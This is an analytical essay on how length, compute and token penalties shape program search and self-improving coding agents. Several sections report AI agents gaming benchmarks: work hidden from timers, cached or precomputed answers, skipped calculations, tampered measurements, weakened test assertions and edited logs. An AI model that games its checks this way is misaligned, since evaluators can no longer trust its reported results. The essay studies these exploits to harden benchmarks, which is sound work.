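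A length penalty counts the whole table if it is in the source file. But a program can instead build the table at startup with one line of Python, which barely lengthens the source but takes 65.5 million steps to run. Neither a length penalty nor a penalty on time per call counts those steps or the memory the table uses.

Building the table saves time only in runs of more than about 65,900 calls. It makes a run of 1,000 calls more than 65 times slower and a run of 10 million calls about 87 times faster. The method is practical only for small inputs, because each extra bit of input doubles the size of the table, and a 32-bit input would need 4.3 billion entries.

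### Levin's exchange rate

*Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) defines Leonid Levin's measure, apart from rounding, as

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : program p outputs x in t steps }.

The logarithm comes from Levin search, a way of searching for programs. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes it as giving a program of length l a share of the computing time proportional to 2^(−l). A program that needs t steps therefore finishes after a total of roughly 2^l · t steps. Levin's measure, l + log₂ t, is the logarithm of that total, or roughly the logarithm of the time a blind search would take to find and run the program.

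If each doubling of running time adds one bit to a program's score, a program that is 30 bits shorter can run 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, times longer and get the same score. Thirty bits is less than four characters of source code, but that slowdown would turn one second of running time into 34 years.

This heavily penalizes stored tables. The table of 65,536 bytes adds 524,288 bits, so it would have to make the program 2^524,288 times faster to be worth including. The measure also excludes very short programs that never finish, because their running time is infinite. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it is computable. Given a program whose total score is c bits, any better program is shorter than c bits and finishes within 2^c steps, so a finite check is enough, although it would usually take far too long to carry out.

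Levin's measure, though, penalizes compute as weakly here as it would have in the Hutter Prize. Suppose a test makes a million calls to the 16-bit function. Building the table at the start reduces the total from 1 billion steps to about 70.5 million, a 14-fold improvement that lowers the score by only 3.8 bits. A 40-character line of code adds 320 bits. The penalty would therefore rule out this optimization and nearly every other one that needs extra code.

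The obvious remedy is to give time more weight. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) treats Levin's measure as one of a continuum of combinations of length and log time, and suggests that the formula could also include other quantities, such as a program's peak memory use. At 100 bits per doubling of running time, the table would add 320 bits and save 383, so the search would accept it. But then someone has to choose the weight, as with λ. Levin's measure also assumes that t includes every step, and real speed tests often fail to count them all.

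### How programs gained speed without doing the work faster

Most of the evidence comes from GPU kernels, small programs that carry out steps such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks in which a language model must write a faster equivalent of a program written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. The speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one, and it counts only if the two programs' results match.

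*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on these tasks with the speed-up as its reward. In the first version, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) ran work in parallel on a part of the GPU's schedule that KernelBench's clock didn't cover, so they scored as faster although the calculation was not. Other programs reduced the size of the problem, or delayed the calculation until the correctness check read the answer, after the clock had stopped.

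A benchmark runs each program many times to get a stable average, so a program can appear faster by doing the calculation once, caching the answer, and returning it every time after that. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speed-ups of more than 1,000× from caching in early runs.

A program can also do the work before timing starts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave agents a script that fine-tunes a language model. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* explains that the task was to make the script faster while preserving the resulting model. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that agents gamed the task in all 21 runs, typically by preparing the answer in advance and storing it.

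Sometimes a program scores well because another processor does its work. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) describes agents that used a GPU in tests of CPU code. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests programs for a specialized AI chip, guards against moving the calculation to the host computer or handing it to an existing library. An agent that calls a language model over the internet uses little processor time of its own, so the score has to count its model tokens too.

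Some programs skipped part of the work. *Kevin* (2025) traces one case to KernelBench running the original program just before the new one. The new program's output could reuse memory that still contained the right answers, so the program could pass after calculating only some of them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, found that about 10% of an earlier model's programs for KernelBench's simplest tasks gamed the test, for example by defining a GPU kernel and never running it.

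Speed tuned to the test inputs is harder to recognize, because the program really is fast on those inputs. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, point out that KernelBench tests each task with a single input configuration, so a program can pass without handling any other. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) responded to similar shortcuts by telling agents not to hard-code the workload's size, random seeds or order of calls. For AlphaDev's fixed-length routines, tests can rule out wrong answers on untested inputs. For example, a routine that sorts all 64 possible lists of six zeros and ones also sorts any six numbers.

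*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of evasions. Its checks rejected 589 submissions from NVIDIA's own optimizing agents, 14.5% of the total. The largest group, 259 submissions, did the calculation at lower precision than the task required and converted the result back. Another 100 did work that the timer didn't measure, and 67 reused stored results. Agents tampered with the measurement in 134 submissions.

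Lower precision is the least clear-cut of these. It trades accuracy for speed, which can be sensible, and Lin and colleagues permit it when the result stays within tight tolerances and the input and output formats match.

The rates in these studies aren't directly comparable. *HPCAgent-Bench* tested finished models under strict rules and flagged only 54 of 10,633 submissions (0.5%) for manual inspection. Li and colleagues trained on scores from a faulty clock and found that a third of programs then exploited it. A self-modified program is closer to Li and colleagues' setup, because its search keeps selecting on the same score.

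### Scores after the repairs

Sakana AI claimed in February 2025 that its system could make PyTorch code 10 to 100 times faster. The company soon acknowledged that the system had bypassed the correctness check in a number of cases (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI later built a stricter benchmark and removed flawed tasks from their KernelBench results. Turing, which builds benchmarks for AI agents, gives figures for a similar revision by Meta, KernelBench-Verified.

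| Result | Problem | Speed-up before | Speed-up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, average | Clock missed some of the work | 18× | 3.12× |
| Lange and colleagues, average | Flawed tasks | 3.13× | 1.49× |
| KernelBench-Verified, best model's average | Fixed inputs and a slow baseline | 1.43× | 0.88× |
| *HPCAgent-Bench*, one program | Stored results | 5,309× | 20× |
| *PERFOPT-Bench*, one program | Substituted build files | 110× | Discarded |

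The *HPCAgent-Bench* row is the cleanest comparison, because the same program ran on repeated inputs and then on new ones. It was still 20 times faster than the baseline on the new inputs, so a program can both cheat and contain a real improvement. In the first row, the two figures come from different stages of training. The median of the later results was only 1.42×, so a few very large speed-ups raised the average. Li and colleagues also used all 250 tasks, including some that others consider flawed, so even 3.12× may be too high.

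The size of Lange and colleagues' correction depends on which tasks they call flawed. *KernelFoundry* (2026) argues that one of their criteria is too strict, and that the language model they used to find some of the flawed tasks was sometimes wrong. For KernelBench-Verified, part of the fall comes from using a faster baseline, which is unrelated to cheating. An average below 1 means that the programs were typically slower than code that was already available.

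### Fresh inputs and outside clocks

The standard fix for caching is to change the inputs on every run. Lin and colleagues also move them to new memory addresses and clear the GPU's cache each time. *HPCAgent-Bench* generates the inputs for the final grade from a secret seed that the agent's test tool never uses.

Testing only on fresh inputs can also hide the benefit of a cache. Suppose 90% of a program's requests in normal use repeat earlier ones, a calculation takes 1,000 steps, and checking the cache takes 5. The cache reduces the average from 1,000 steps to 105. On test inputs that never repeat, the same program takes 1,005 steps, so a compute penalty would reject it. Inputs within a test should therefore repeat about as often as real ones do, but none should be reused from earlier tests.

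Detecting hidden work requires a timer that the program cannot reach. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into a real AI framework and times the whole system from a separate process. The time then includes work on any thread or GPU queue, and a kernel that returns outdated results soon makes the language model running in the framework less accurate. The drawback is that a large speedup in one kernel may barely change the total time. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the total, making it twice as fast shortens the total by only 2.5%. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) finds that measured improvements can change from one machine to another, especially when they are close to zero.

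Very short tasks have a similar problem, because starting the GPU can take much longer than the calculation. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged the inputs for this reason, which raised one simple operation's running time from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

Timing noise also makes the winning program look faster than it is. If a search times 100 equally fast programs once each, with a typical random error of 2%, the winner will appear about 5% faster than the rest. Timing the winner again removes most of this bias. Li and colleagues timed each candidate for 30 minutes and repeated the measurement on a second GPU if the speed-up was above 3×. At that rate, 1,000 candidates take 500 GPU-hours, so the search can use far more computing time than its programs will save.

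### Limits on believable speed

Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do each task:

shortest time = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

A task that moves 8 gigabytes through a GPU with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second needs at least a millisecond. Any program that appears to take less is reviewed. This catches the most extreme results but misses a fake speed-up if the reported time is still above the minimum.

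A speed limit calculated from the sizes of the data, and not their values, can also flag legitimate programs. Li and colleagues' model found a real 64× speed-up for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal, by scaling each row instead of doing the full multiplication. A limit based on the full multiplication could make that speed-up look impossible.

In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu and colleagues cap the reward instead. A correct program gets 1 point plus its speed-up, but speed-ups above 3× count as 3×. A fake speed-up of 1,000× then earns no more than a genuine one of 3×, though it still earns the maximum. The cap also means that improving a genuine speed-up from 3× to 10× adds no reward.

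Some fixes also restrict legitimate programs. To stop agents from hiding work, Lin and colleagues prohibit running several queues of GPU work at once, even though programs can also use this to save time. They accept the restriction because the heavy calculations in language models typically gain little from multiple queues.

### Charging for preparation and memory

Stored answers need a different repair, because a table is legitimate if it saves more than it costs. One way is to spread the preparation over all the calls and put a price on memory:

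cost per call = preparation ÷ number of calls + time per call + price × memory.

The clock has to start before the program loads, and each test has to begin with a clean copy of the program. Otherwise, a self-modified program can store answers during one test and use them in the next instead of recomputing them.

Both the number of calls and the penalty for memory have to be set using information from outside the test. A test with 10 million calls would accept the 16-bit table even for a program that people use twice a day. The right penalty for memory depends on the machine. On a server with gigabytes to spare, 65,536 bytes are negligible, but a small sensor may not have that much memory.

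## Self-improving agents selected on score and cost

Most searches over self-rewriting agents select agents by the tasks they solve and ignore the size of their harnesses. A few also take money, time or model tokens into account. None of these measures covers the whole agent, because much of its behaviour comes from a language model whose parameters the measures leave out.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors select on

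The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from an agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. In 80 rounds of self-modification, Zhang and colleagues raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 20% to 50%. The search chooses parents by score and number of offspring, and the archive accepts any new version that compiles and can still edit code. Neither rule includes size or cost. Every archived version keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so the search never drops one for being bloated.

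One argument for this leniency is that a penalty at every step could remove a temporarily oversized version before a descendant can simplify it. Sakana AI reports that some ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their own parents.

Later systems mostly change how the search uses evidence about performance. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its clade, the agent and its descendants. The system in *The View from Nowhere* (2026) bases each edit on patterns of success and failure across the whole population. According to Shah and Kathrotia's *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), the Mendel Gödel Machine also uses information about which earlier edits the search accepted.

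Some other searches do take cost into account. SoL-Pi, another system in Shah and Kathrotia's survey, keeps an edit only if it improves the trade-off curve between tasks solved and tokens used. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) evolves written rules for a coding agent and rewards rules that lead to shorter code and lower resource use, provided only that average correctness stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 80% and the current rules reach 90%, the search can give up ten points of correctness for shorter code. The length score applies to the code the agent writes for its tasks, not the rules, so the rules can grow as long as reading them doesn't use too many resources.

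### A price in dollars and seconds

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built the clearest example of a penalty with fixed weights. The version with the highest utility writes the next one, where

utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 s).

Cost and time are per problem and count only up to $10 and 300 seconds. A run that hits the time limit loses half its utility. Under these weights, an extra dollar lowers utility as much as a drop of five percentage points in score, and an extra minute lowers it as much as a drop of ten.

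An agent that instantly submits an empty answer gets a utility of about 0.5, and so does one that solves every problem for $10 in just under 300 seconds. The starting agent's published averages give about 0.59, ignoring timeouts, which is only 0.09 more than an agent that does nothing. The search still didn't settle on empty answers. By the last of 15 rounds, utility was about 0.68, and roughly four-fifths of the increase came from better scores. The search might have failed this way if it had started from a weaker agent.

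The run also shows that token use can rise while dollar cost falls. Average use per problem rose from 0.24 to 0.30 million tokens, but the average cost fell from $1.91 to $1.70. Providers charge less for cached tokens, which they have recently processed, but the number of uncached tokens rose too, so the mix of models, or of input and output tokens, probably also changed. A penalty on tokens would therefore count against the final agent, even though a penalty on dollars counts in its favour.

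### The token rule in RRSI

Xia and colleagues set a limit on cost growth that depends on how much an edit helps. Their method, Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI), first runs the unchanged harness several times to estimate the noise in its score. An edit whose gain exceeds the noise has to satisfy

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ × ΔS,

where ΔS is the gain in score, as a fraction, and ΔC is the relative rise in policy tokens per run. Policy tokens are those used by the fixed model that carries out the tasks, here Claude Opus 4.8. The constant β₀ is a small allowance for any edit, and β₁ sets how much extra token use a gain can justify. The last column follows from the other figures.

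| Tasks used in the search | Noise allowance, in points | β₀ | β₁ | Gain needed to double token use, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.7 | 0.10 | 44.5 | 2.0 |
| Legal work | 0.4 | 0.10 | 35.4 | 2.5 |
| Engineering design | 2.0 | 0.15 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

In the coding search, each harness attempted 89 tasks twice, and the search allowed 25% more tokens for each additional pass. An edit that gained seven passes could raise token use by up to 185%, and the search accepted one that raised it by 130%. Xia and colleagues chose the constants after looking at the opening rounds, so that the search would accept the largest real improvement and reject a marginal one.

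The coding rule is fairly loose. The noise allowance is three passes, so the smallest gain the rule applies to is four passes, which allows a 110% rise in token use. The limit is also relative to the current harness, so allowances multiply, and spreading the same total gain over several edits allows more token use. Three edits worth four passes each could raise token use to 2.1³, or about 9.3 times its original level, while a single edit worth all 12 passes could raise it only to 4.1 times.

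When an edit's gain is within the noise, the search accepts it only if its weighted credits add up to a positive total. An edit earns credit for lowering token use and for introducing a type of component that no accepted edit has touched before, such as a memory or a subagent (a helper agent that the main one calls). Outside coding, a small rise in score also earns some credit. The search rejected one coding edit that gained 1.69 points, just inside the noise, but raised token use by 26.1%. The credit for new components works against simplicity, because a harness can acquire its first subagent without any reliable gain in score.

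Cost affects only whether an edit is admissible. Among admissible candidates, the search picks the one with the highest score, even if another scores almost as well with half the tokens.

### Edit budgets, deletions and the critic

Three more restraints apply to the harness itself. An edit budget limits how many separate changes one candidate can combine. It starts at three or four and falls to one by the end, following

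b(t) = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T)),

rounded to a whole number, where t is the current round and T is the total number of rounds. With fewer changes at once, the search can tell more easily which of them helped. Shah and Kathrotia describe this as a limit on changed lines or prompt tokens, but Xia and colleagues count edits, and one edit can be any length.

The second restraint is pruning. If edits to a type of component have brought no measured gain for four or five rounds, the search prompts the proposer to delete what they added. Pruning can miss useless edits, because all the edits in a candidate share its measured gain, and a useless one looks productive if it arrived with a good one. Deletions must also pass the selection rules. In the coding search, deleting code that never runs earns no credit, so such a deletion is accepted only if noise makes it look like an improvement.

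A critic, which like the proposer is Claude Opus 4.8, is supposed to catch such code before testing. It reads the changed lines and rejects edits that add inert code or contain task names, answers or other benchmark-specific material. In the coding search it screened 38 candidates and rejected one, because the edit changed a different component from the one it declared. The proposer may rarely have written inert code, or the critic may rarely have noticed it.

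A candidate must also score no lower than the best score so far minus the noise allowance. One edit reduced token use by 13.6% but lost 2.81 points, so the search rejected it. This floor rules out the easiest way to save tokens, which is to do less of the work.

### What the ablation can and cannot separate

Xia and colleagues repeated the legal-work search with groups of restraints removed. "Unfamiliar tasks" is the average over three benchmarks that the search did not use.

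| Search | Own tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Million tokens per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No restraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| No proposal restraints | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| No acceptance restraints | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| All restraints (RRSI) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

A second run of the full method averaged 43.7 on the unfamiliar tasks, so its 43.6 was probably not luck.

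No ablation row removes only the token rule. Dropping the acceptance restraints raised token use by 48%, and the token rule is probably responsible for much of that difference. But those restraints also include the noise rules, which might explain the better transfer on their own. Xia and colleagues also list pruning and the critic among the selection rules in one place and on the proposal side in another, so it is unclear which row left them out. Removing only the limit on ΔC would show how much a cost penalty contributes to generalization.

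The evolved harnesses give a plausible reason why token use and overfitting went together here. TTHE, one of the earlier methods in the comparison, produced about 8,500 words of standing instructions, roughly 1,000 of which applied only to marked-up legal documents. The model read those 1,000 words on every trial, though they were useless on the other benchmarks, and the harness averaged 38.0 on unfamiliar tasks, below its starting score. RRSI accepted only four of 32 edits. One made the agent recheck its coverage before finishing, and the other three were short programs that checked the finished file for omissions.

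A token measure favours this kind of change because a check written as a prompt uses tokens each time the model reads it, while the same check in Python uses none until it reports a problem. Moving logic from prompts into code is relocation, and here it was probably also good engineering. The source code still grew, and the token count doesn't measure that growth.

### What tokens and dollars leave out

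RRSI's cost measure counts only policy tokens. Robeyns and colleagues measure cost in dollars and seconds, which covers more, but neither approach covers everything that makes an agent complex.

| Part of the agent | Policy tokens | Dollars and seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Every time the model reads them | Every time, at the provider's price |
| Program code | No | Only its running time |
| Tool running time | No | Yes, up to the limit |
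| Stored memory | Only what the model reads | Only what the model reads |
| Calls to other models | No | Yes, if each call has a price |
| The search itself | No | No |

Stored memory is easy to overlook because an agent can keep a million lines of notes on past tasks and load only the ten relevant lines for each new task. Its token use stays low, but its behaviour depends on the whole file, so an auditor would have to read all of it to know what the agent might do.

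Calls to other models are a larger gap in RRSI's cost measure, which counts policy tokens. Suppose a harness uses 2.4 million policy tokens per task, and an edit adds a tool that sends 1.5 million tokens of documents to a second model instead and returns summaries totalling 0.1 million. Policy tokens fall by 58%, to 1.0 million, but the two models together still process at least 2.5 million. None of the four edits that RRSI accepted for legal work did this, but an edit that did would have scored better on its cost measure. If a subagent runs on the policy model, its tokens are presumably counted.

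### One line that calls a model

Calling a language model is the strongest form of relocation. A set of rules for handling refund requests might take hundreds of lines. This function takes two:

```python
def refund(message):
    return ask_model("Answer yes or no. Refund this customer? " + message) == "yes"
```

A function that only sends a prompt to a language model has a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and a few dozen tokens, and its compressed size doesn't account for the model either. Yet its behaviour depends on a model with billions of parameters. An ordinary library call also runs code that these measures don't count, but a library function does one documented job. The same model call can replace almost any function in the program if someone changes the prompt, and the provider can change its behaviour without touching the source.

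A call to a model can easily move general knowledge and judgement outside the measured program, but private data still has to be stored somewhere. A model can't supply the 12 arbitrary delivery fees in the earlier example unless they are in its prompt or its training data.

Agents can't be barred from calling models, since a harness exists to make those calls. If every candidate uses the same fixed model, its parameters add the same amount to each total, as a shared interpreter would, so omitting them doesn't change the ranking. The resulting measure is description length conditional on the model. Counting prompts and model tokens then roughly indicates how much work each candidate delegates to the model. The comparison is no longer valid once a candidate can choose a different model.

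Robeyns and colleagues saw a mild case. Their agent ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had a reasoning subagent that used OpenAI's o3-mini. On two sets of hard mathematics and science questions, the main agent in many runs passed the problem to o3-mini. On its own, o3-mini scored 87% and 79% at its high-effort setting, while the whole system averaged 76%. A size penalty would have favoured deleting nearly everything except the line that forwards the question, which might have raised the score on these tasks. That would make the harness simpler to maintain but wouldn't help anyone understand why the agent gives a certain answer.

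Dollar cost at least includes the second model. But prices depend on competition and discounts as well as computation, so a search could lower its cost by switching to a provider with a temporary discount.

### Token caps and agents that give up

Shah and Kathrotia identify prompt growth as a recurring failure in self-improving harnesses. An optimizer responds to one random failure by adding a rule to the instructions, as if a missing rule had caused it. Nothing removes the rule later, so the instructions grow and start to contradict each other. The warning sign is a longer prompt with no gain on validation tasks. They recommend waiting until a failure recurs before adding a rule, and deleting rules that don't help.

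They also tested a fixed limit on tokens. A 142-line harness had to fix bugs in two Python projects, with 12 turns per task. One search rewrote all four of the harness's files at once, without validation or a token limit. Another changed one file at a time and accepted an edit only if it passed validation, its new lines ran, and the agent used no more than 110,000 tokens per task. A third search could only add written rules. Each final harness attempted 40 new tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model used in the searches, and with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

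| Harness | Solved, Flash | Tokens per task, Flash | Solved, Argon | Tokens per task, Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 2 | 114,800 | 4 | 140,400 |
| Written rules only | 1 | 60,500 | 6 | 143,900 |
| Full rewrite | 17 | 451,600 | 12 | 284,700 |
| One file at a time, with limits | 16 | 46,700 | 15 | 64,800 |

With Flash, the restricted search solved one task fewer than the full rewrite but used about a tenth of the tokens. The full rewrite had raised the turn limit to 28 and left old file contents in the context, so the model kept rereading them. The restricted harness shortened observations more than two turns old and showed only part of each file. Both changes add code, so the source almost certainly grew while token use fell.

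Like Xia and colleagues' experiment, this one doesn't isolate the effect of the token limit. The restricted search also had the validation step and 100 test runs, while the others had 24 runs. The token limit visibly counted against one edit, which raised the turn limit from 12 to 18, but the search would have rejected that edit anyway because it lowered validation accuracy.

With Flash, the harness with written rules used about half as many tokens per task as the starting version because the agent often stopped early. Its first rule prohibited finishing without a tested change, yet on one of the two projects the share of runs that did so doubled from 15% to 30%. A penalty on tokens per task would have rewarded stopping early, but a penalty on tokens per solved task would not have, because that figure rose slightly, from 2.30 to 2.42 million. The restricted harness used only 117,000 tokens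 per solved task.

A token limit requires a counter that the agent cannot alter. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which agents weakened test assertions and coding harnesses could delete their own logs. An agent that can edit a log can change any token count taken from it, so the count should come from the service that runs the model.

### Tokens spent on the search

Neither kind of cost limit covers the search itself. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that testing M candidates on N tasks takes MN runs. In the legal-work search, RRSI tested 32 candidates twice on each of 120 tasks, for 7,680 runs. If the candidates' token use per run fell between that of the first harness (1.56 million) and the last (2.42 million), the tests took about 12 to 19 billion tokens, not counting those used by the models that proposed and criticized the edits. Because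 the final harness uses more tokens per run than the original, later runs can't make up for the tokens used in the search, so only the higher scores can justify it.

By contrast, Shah and Kathrotia's restricted search lowered use by 68,100 tokens per task, and they calculate that the saving covers all 100 test runs in fewer than 100 later tasks.

Agents that keep improving themselves while in use also keep spending tokens on the search for improvements. *The RSI Tax* (2026) finds that repeatedly verifying changes can take more tokens than the tasks themselves, and that a substantial share of the spending goes into notes, tools or other products that no later task uses. A simple adaptive method reached competitive accuracy at much lower cost. A penalty on tokens per task would miss this waste because it occurs between tasks.

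*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) controls for the compute used in search by comparing several methods under the same budget of 145.79 million tokens. Its own method, which predicts the effects of some edits before making them, does 2.9–3.9% better than the alternatives. The equal budget makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't reward any single search for stopping early or for choosing edits that take little compute to test.

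### Line counts that exclude the tables

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) measured the size of the programs agents write when size is not penalized. Claude Opus 5 improved programs for six tasks over 15 sessions, with ten runs for each version of its instructions. The versions differed in a short statement of values. The "openness" statement favours bold rewrites, the "conservation" statement favours the smallest, most thoroughly checked step, and a control statement says that the agent has no values. The table gives the average number of lines in the final programs. Its last column gives the correlation between lines and score across all runs on a task, including runs with other statements.

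| Task | Openness | No values | Conservation | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a polygon around target points | 1,771 | 949 | 395 | +0.54 |
| Packing circles | 1,541 | 958 | 832 | +0.13 |
| Matching product records | 1,128 | 507 | 506 | +0.18 |
| The game 2048 | 438 | 306 | 208 | −0.02 |
| Finding formulas | 2,022 | 1,053 | 890 | +0.46 |
| A version of Tetris | 402 | 270 | 197 | +0.43 |

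Across all six tasks, score had an average correlation of 0.29 with both line count and cyclomatic complexity, compared with 0.11 with the money spent on building the program. Openness scored significantly above the control overall, and conservation scored below it.

Extra code can reflect a different algorithm rather than bloat. In the polygon task, every openness program used a more general search method than the conservation programs did, which accounted for much of the extra code. The correlation still doesn't show that adding code helps, because an agent told to try bold changes may both find better algorithms and leave more clutter. Two language-model reviewers did rate the openness programs as harder to maintain on average. On the formula task, conservation used fewer lines than the control and averaged a slightly higher score, although the difference could easily be chance.

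The line counts exclude embedded data, although on some tasks much of a program's performance depends on it. The best 2048 and Tetris programs both evaluate positions with a learned lookup table. A table with thousands of learned values adds nothing to the line count, whereas a hand-written evaluation function would be counted in full. The near-zero correlation for 2048 is therefore between the score and the amount of code outside the table.

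Another of the value statements included the instruction "one rule for every case, not a table tuned case by case". The 2048 programs written under it averaged 78,627 points, against 126,177 for the control. The same statement also limited the agent to its share of the machine, so the instruction against tables may not explain the lower scores. But if a penalty that counts data had the same effect as that instruction, it could substantially lower scores on tasks where a learned table is the best solution.

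### Asking for simplicity in words

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, encourages simplicity through written instructions. It uses a single agent that keeps improving a piece of code along a single path (Fortune, 2026). Its instruction file "explicitly rewards deletions that maintain performance", according to the online lesson *Karpathy's Autoresearch*. Removing code without making the result worse therefore counts as progress, which counters the buildup of dead code that can occur when edits are selected only on score.

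When the agent judges for itself whether a change is simpler, without a formula, it has no count to lower by packing or moving code, and nobody has to choose a penalty weight. Its judgement can account for things a line count misses, such as a confusing name or a misplaced table, but it can also drift towards whatever style the model favours.

According to the lesson, the rule prevented bloat over more than 100 rounds. There seems to be no published comparison of runs with and without the rule. One user reported on X that an overnight run improved its model by simplifying it, but this was a single run, and a simpler neural network doesn't necessarily come from a shorter program.

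Shah and Kathrotia's agent broke the first of its written rules more often after reading it, which is a reason for caution. A simplicity rule could be easier to follow, because the agent applies it to a finished change and can compare two versions. Even an agent that follows the rule perfectly can delete too much, including code that recovers from a rare crash the tests never trigger.
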